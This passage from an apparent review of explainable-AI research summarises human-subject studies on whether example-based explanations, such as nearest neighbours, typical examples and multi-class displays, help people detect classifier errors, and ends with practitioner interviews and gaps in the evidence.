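A relevance measure can pass every automatic test and still select examples that don't help people. Experiments with people measure four outcomes. Preference is which explanation people say they like, and trust is how much confidence they place in the classifier. Joint accuracy is the share of decisions a person gets right with the classifier's help. Error detection is the share of the classifier's mistakes that the person rejects.

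Joint accuracy and error detection can move in opposite directions. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every prediction reaches a joint accuracy of 90% without catching any errors. An explanation that makes people suspicious may help them catch errors but lower joint accuracy, because they also reject correct predictions.

### Close examples and typical examples

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tested which training examples help people judge predictions in a field they don't know. They recruited 98 native English speakers online and asked them to judge how a network had classified handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each participant saw 36 digits, half of them misclassified, and each digit appeared with three training images from the predicted class.

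One group saw the nearest neighbours, which a program found by comparing the network's activations. The other group saw typical members of the class. To find these, Ford and Keane built a prototype $P_c$ for each class $c$ by taking the median value of every pixel across the class. They then scored each training image $x_i$ in the class by its distance from the prototype:

$$L(x_i) = \sum_{m} \|M_m \odot (x_i - P_c)\|^2.$$

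Each mask $M_m$ keeps only the pixels in one region that matters to the network's predictions for the class. The program shows the three images with the lowest scores.

Participants rated how correct each prediction was on a scale from 1 to 5. For digits the classifier misread, the average rating was 2.49 with typical examples and 2.83 with nearest neighbours, a significant difference, so typical examples made people more doubtful of errors. For correct predictions, the averages were almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. A misread digit probably looks out of place beside three typical members of the wrong class, while its nearest neighbours in that class may share its odd strokes.

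The automatic tests would not have predicted this result. Both groups saw only images from the predicted class, so both displays would always pass the identical class test. The typical images were also farther from the test image than the nearest neighbours were, with average distances of 6.87 and 4.92.

The formula for $L$ doesn't include the test image. Unless the program first narrows the class to images near the test image, everyone who asks about a digit labelled "4" sees the same three training images. These images help people check an answer, but people learn little from them about why the network misread this particular digit. Ford and Keane also had no group that saw predictions without examples, so their experiment compares two ways of choosing examples but doesn't test whether either is better than showing none.

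### Ratings of explanations and predictions

Much of the earlier work asked people for ratings. Cunningham and colleagues found that users rate cases above rules. This is evidence that people find cases convincing, but not that cases help them notice a wrong prediction. *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations of deep networks, and Kenny and colleagues cite it as evidence that users strongly prefer examples.

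Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring error detection. In *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers Using Post-Hoc Explanations-by-Example*, they studied the effects of examples and of the classifier's error rate. They reported that examples changed people's judgments of how correct the classifier's mistakes were.

In a 2023 experiment, Kenny and colleagues tested whether marking the part of the image that affected the prediction helps. They showed 163 online participants 24 photographs that a network had misclassified and eight that it had classified correctly, each with a training example. For half of the errors, boxes marked an important region in the test image and the matching region in the training image. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the network's label was correct.

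For most errors, the box made no clear difference. Kenny and colleagues then looked separately at errors that people had found fairly plausible, such as a pot pie decorated with lemons that the network labelled "lemon". In one of the two sets of photographs, the average rating for these errors was 3.04 with the box and 2.83 without it. They consider this a benefit, because the box shows that the network was using the lemons. But the evidence is weak, because they defined the group of plausible errors after seeing the ratings, the group contained only four photographs in that set, and the result was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.036), which looks for a difference in one direction.

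The same result could also count as a failure, because if the dataset's label is right, the box made people more willing to accept a mistake. But people were right to change their minds if "lemon" is a fair description of the photograph. When the label is debatable, a rating of correctness can't show whether the box helped or misled them.

### Nearest neighbours compared with heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured participants' decisions instead of their opinions. They asked 320 online participants to accept or reject a network's labels for either everyday photographs from ImageNet or photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. Every participant saw the image, the predicted label and the network's confidence. Some also saw either a heatmap marking important pixels or the three training images from the predicted class whose embeddings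 were nearest to the image's.

The researchers used equal numbers of correctly classified, misclassified and adversarial images, so two thirds of the network's labels were wrong. An adversarial image contains small changes made to fool the network. The table gives the average share of correct decisions. GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation are heatmap methods that use the network, while the salient-object heatmap comes from a separate program that marks the main object in any photograph.

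| Display | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, participants shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than those shown GradCAM or salient-object heatmaps, but the researchers do not report a significant advantage over showing the confidence score alone. On dog images, participants shown nearest neighbours did significantly worse than those shown only the confidence score.

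Before each question, every participant read a short definition of the predicted label and saw three random training images that the network had confidently and correctly assigned to that class. This makes the comparison stricter than it looks, because even the group without an explanation had seen roughly what a label lookup would return. The difference of 3.6 percentage points on ImageNet is therefore roughly what close examples add to random ones from the same class.

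Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also estimated how accurate people would be on ordinary photographs, by excluding adversarial images and weighting the rest by how often each kind occurs. They compared people with a rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence passes a threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people who saw nearest neighbours scored about four points higher than that. On dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people did worse than the rule with every display except nearest neighbours, with which they reached 82.9%.

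Nearest neighbours therefore harmed decisions about dogs in the experiment's mixture of images, but gave the best results in the estimate for ordinary images. The difference probably comes from how often the network is wrong in each case. It classifies 71% of ordinary dog photographs correctly and with high confidence. People who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right and lowers it when most are wrong.

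Explanations were most clearly harmful on the adversarial dog photographs. Participants did best on these with the confidence score alone, and adding any explanation tended to make them agree with the wrong label. The nearest neighbours often came from a breed almost identical to the true one, and few participants knew enough about dogs to tell the two apart.

In a smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw nearest neighbours also did better than the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps, making 76.7% of their decisions correctly compared with 68.0%. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

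The researchers also checked whether automatic scores for heatmaps predict how much the heatmaps help people. They used three common scores, which measure whether a heatmap covers the object a person has outlined in the photograph. The scores' correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. None of these experiments included the same check for relevance measures, so a high score in the class or subclass test could still predict usefulness better than these heatmap scores do.

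### When every example supports the prediction

When the classifier is wrong, a measure that passes the identical class test returns an example of the wrong class, usually one that looks much like the test input, so the user sees support for the wrong prediction. Hanawa and colleagues worried that people would abandon an accurate model if its explanations looked broken. These experiments suggest the opposite risk, that people accept wrong predictions because the explanations look good.

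*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment on bird species in which people who saw examples from the predicted class accepted 81.5% of the wrong predictions. It also lists a study of human intuition and reliance on AI by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) among the experiments where nearest neighbours improved people's decisions. That study also took its examples only from the predicted class. Examples can therefore improve decisions overall and still leave people accepting many errors.

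Over-reliance also occurs with explanations other than training examples. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's predictions more often when they read a neutral written explanation than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The effect seemed to fade when the explanations were written to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because participants no longer found them convincing.

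Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tried to improve example-based explanations by showing the nearest training image from each of the classes that the classifier ranks as most probable. For a photograph that the classifier labels "Caspian tern", the user sees a training image of a Caspian tern beside images of four similar species, and can check whether one of those is a better match.

They tested this display on 60 people from their own institution. Of these, 33 saw five images from the predicted class, and 27 saw one image from each of the five most probable classes. Each participant accepted or rejected the predicted species for 30 photographs, drawn from a pool in which half of the predictions were wrong.

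| Result | Five images from the predicted class | One image from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Correct decisions overall | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People accepted 78% of the wrong predictions when all the examples came from the predicted class, and 51% with the wider display, which showed examples from five classes. The five-class group also rejected more correct predictions, so part of the change could be general suspicion. But this doesn't explain the whole difference. If the one-class group had rejected extra predictions at random until it accepted 79.8% of the correct ones, as the five-class group did, it would have caught about 32% of the errors. The five-class group caught 49%, so it was better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

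If people kept accepting correct and incorrect predictions at the same rates, the wider display would improve joint accuracy only when the classifier was wrong more than about 29% of the time. The bird classifier in the experiment was right 88.6% of the time on the full test set. At that accuracy, people would decide correctly about 83% of the time with examples from one class and 76% with examples from five, so they would do better by accepting every prediction.

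Joint accuracy may be the wrong goal when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. At the bird classifier's usual error rate, users with the wider display would reject about three more correct labels for every extra error they caught. The display would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong label did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. In medical screening, for instance, a missed disease may be many times worse than an unnecessary second look. But Nguyen, Chen and colleagues warn that the display could lower users' confidence enough to harm urgent decisions.

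The researchers also found that a close neighbour from the predicted class is weak evidence, because a wrong species can easily contain a closer match than the right one. They took the ten most probable classes for each bird photograph and ranked them only by how similar the photograph's embedding was to its nearest neighbour in each class. This ranking put the right species first 60% of the time, compared with 86% for the classifier's own ranking.

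The display with five classes would fail the top-5 identical class test for every input, because four of its five examples are deliberately taken from classes other than the predicted one. This doesn't rule out using the test to choose the example that represents the prediction, since the program still picks that image from the predicted class. But a developer who used the top-$k$ test to choose a complete display would reject the one that helped people find more than twice as many errors.

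Ford and Keane reduced people's belief in the classifier's errors with a different remedy, showing typical examples of only the predicted class. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so they don't show which remedy works better. A person who doesn't know that similar species exist may benefit more from seeing them than from seeing a better example of the predicted species.

### What practitioners ask for

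*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who work with machine learning in areas such as health care, recruitment and autonomous driving. Six developed models, and four used systems that others had built. None knew of training data attribution before the interview.

The users' main difficulty was knowing when to trust the system. A doctor was interested in training cases similar to the current patient, which requires measuring similarity rather than influence. The doctor also complained that a heatmap over part of a lung didn't explain why the program had diagnosed a collapsed area rather than fluid around the lung. Examples from several probable classes address that question directly. But the doctor hardly had time to look at explanations, and called going back and forth with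 the system "absolutely unrealistic".

The developers wanted to find faults in their data, such as wrong labels, missing values, outdated records and differences between the training data and the inputs the model receives in use. Some wanted to see examples close to the boundary between two classes, or examples on which the model was very confident. One developer doubted that any single training example could be informative in a large dataset and preferred to look at whole collections.

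Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) used the same ten interviews to design a survey of 31 model developers, which they report in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*. Participants imagined debugging a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. For each model, they examined one wrong prediction and adjusted a tool that listed relevant training examples. They chose what the tool should do to the examples, how it should measure the effect, and how many examples it should show, up to ten.

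| Choice | Bird classifier | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the examples | 33% | 42% |
| Change their labels | 30% | 16% |
| Give them more weight | 37% | 42% |
| Measure the loss | 60% | 35% |
| Measure the probability of the true label | 30% | 23% |
| Measure the probability of the predicted label | 10% | 42% |
| Show one example | 0% | 0% |
| Show ten examples | 67% | 61% |

No participant chose to remove a single example and measure the loss, which corresponds to leave-one-out influence, the quantity that much of the research tries to estimate. Eleven of the 61 submitted settings combined removal and loss for a group of examples. Developers who chose groups explained that several examples gave them an overview of the error and let them check their own theory about its cause. The tool allowed at most ten examples, so some participants may have wanted more.

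Developers often chose an action based on what they thought had gone wrong. A developer who suspects a labelling error wants to know what would happen if the label changed, while one who thinks the training set contains too few birds of one species wants to know what adding more would do, which removing existing photographs doesn't show. Some participants also wanted to start from a group of similar errors, since a single wrong prediction might be part of a wider problem.

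Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues report no significant preference for any action or measure of the effect. This conclusion seems too strong for the bird classifier, where 18 of 30 participants chose the loss, 9 the probability of the true label and 3 the probability of the predicted label. If all three options were equally popular, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.003 under a chi-squared test. The choices may also reflect the tool more than the developers' needs, because some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that most improved the model's performance.

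These findings support group attribution more clearly than they support any particular relevance measure. They also agree with the retraining experiments, in which the effect of removing one example was often too small to separate from noise. But both studies recruited participants partly through personal contacts. Stated needs also aren't evidence that a tool would help, since a developer who asks for ten examples might find the fault no faster than with one.

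### Gaps in the evidence

Most of the experiments used photographs or handwritten digits, which people can compare at a glance. Credit records and long medical reports are harder to compare, so examples may help less with them. The participants were mostly paid online workers or volunteers who had nothing to lose by accepting a wrong label. The researchers also included a far higher rate of errors than most deployed classifiers make, and people who see an error in half of cases may be more careful than people who see one in fifty.

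Few experiments compare relevance measures. Researchers have usually compared examples with heatmaps, or different ways of arranging neighbours, and they mostly found the neighbours by the similarity of their embeddings or other activations. None of the experiments described here showed people examples chosen by Grad-Cos, influence functions or TRAK, so it is unknown whether the large differences between these measures in automatic tests matter to users. Displays that show only examples from the predicted class also remove Grad-Cos's advantage in matching labels.

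Researchers could test this by giving each group of participants examples from a different measure, with random examples from the predicted class as a control. They would also need to measure whether people understand the classifier better, as well as whether they make better decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a suitable design for heatmaps. It varies how much of a heatmap covers the feature that determines the AI's answer. Participants practise with feedback, then predict the AI's answers without it. A version for training examples could replace some of the most influential examples with random ones from the same class and measure whether people's predictions get worse.

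Some researchers want to replace participants with language models, which would make such comparisons much cheaper. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), a language model takes the place of a participant guessing which of two classes a census record belongs to. It receives the AI's prediction and the two nearest training records, each with its true label and the AI's label. Showing the AI's labels for these neighbours could help people too, since a mistake on a similar record is a reason to doubt the prediction. But a convincing neighbour may mislead a language model less often than it misleads a person, so researchers would need to check the model's decisions against those of real participants before using it to choose between relevance measures.
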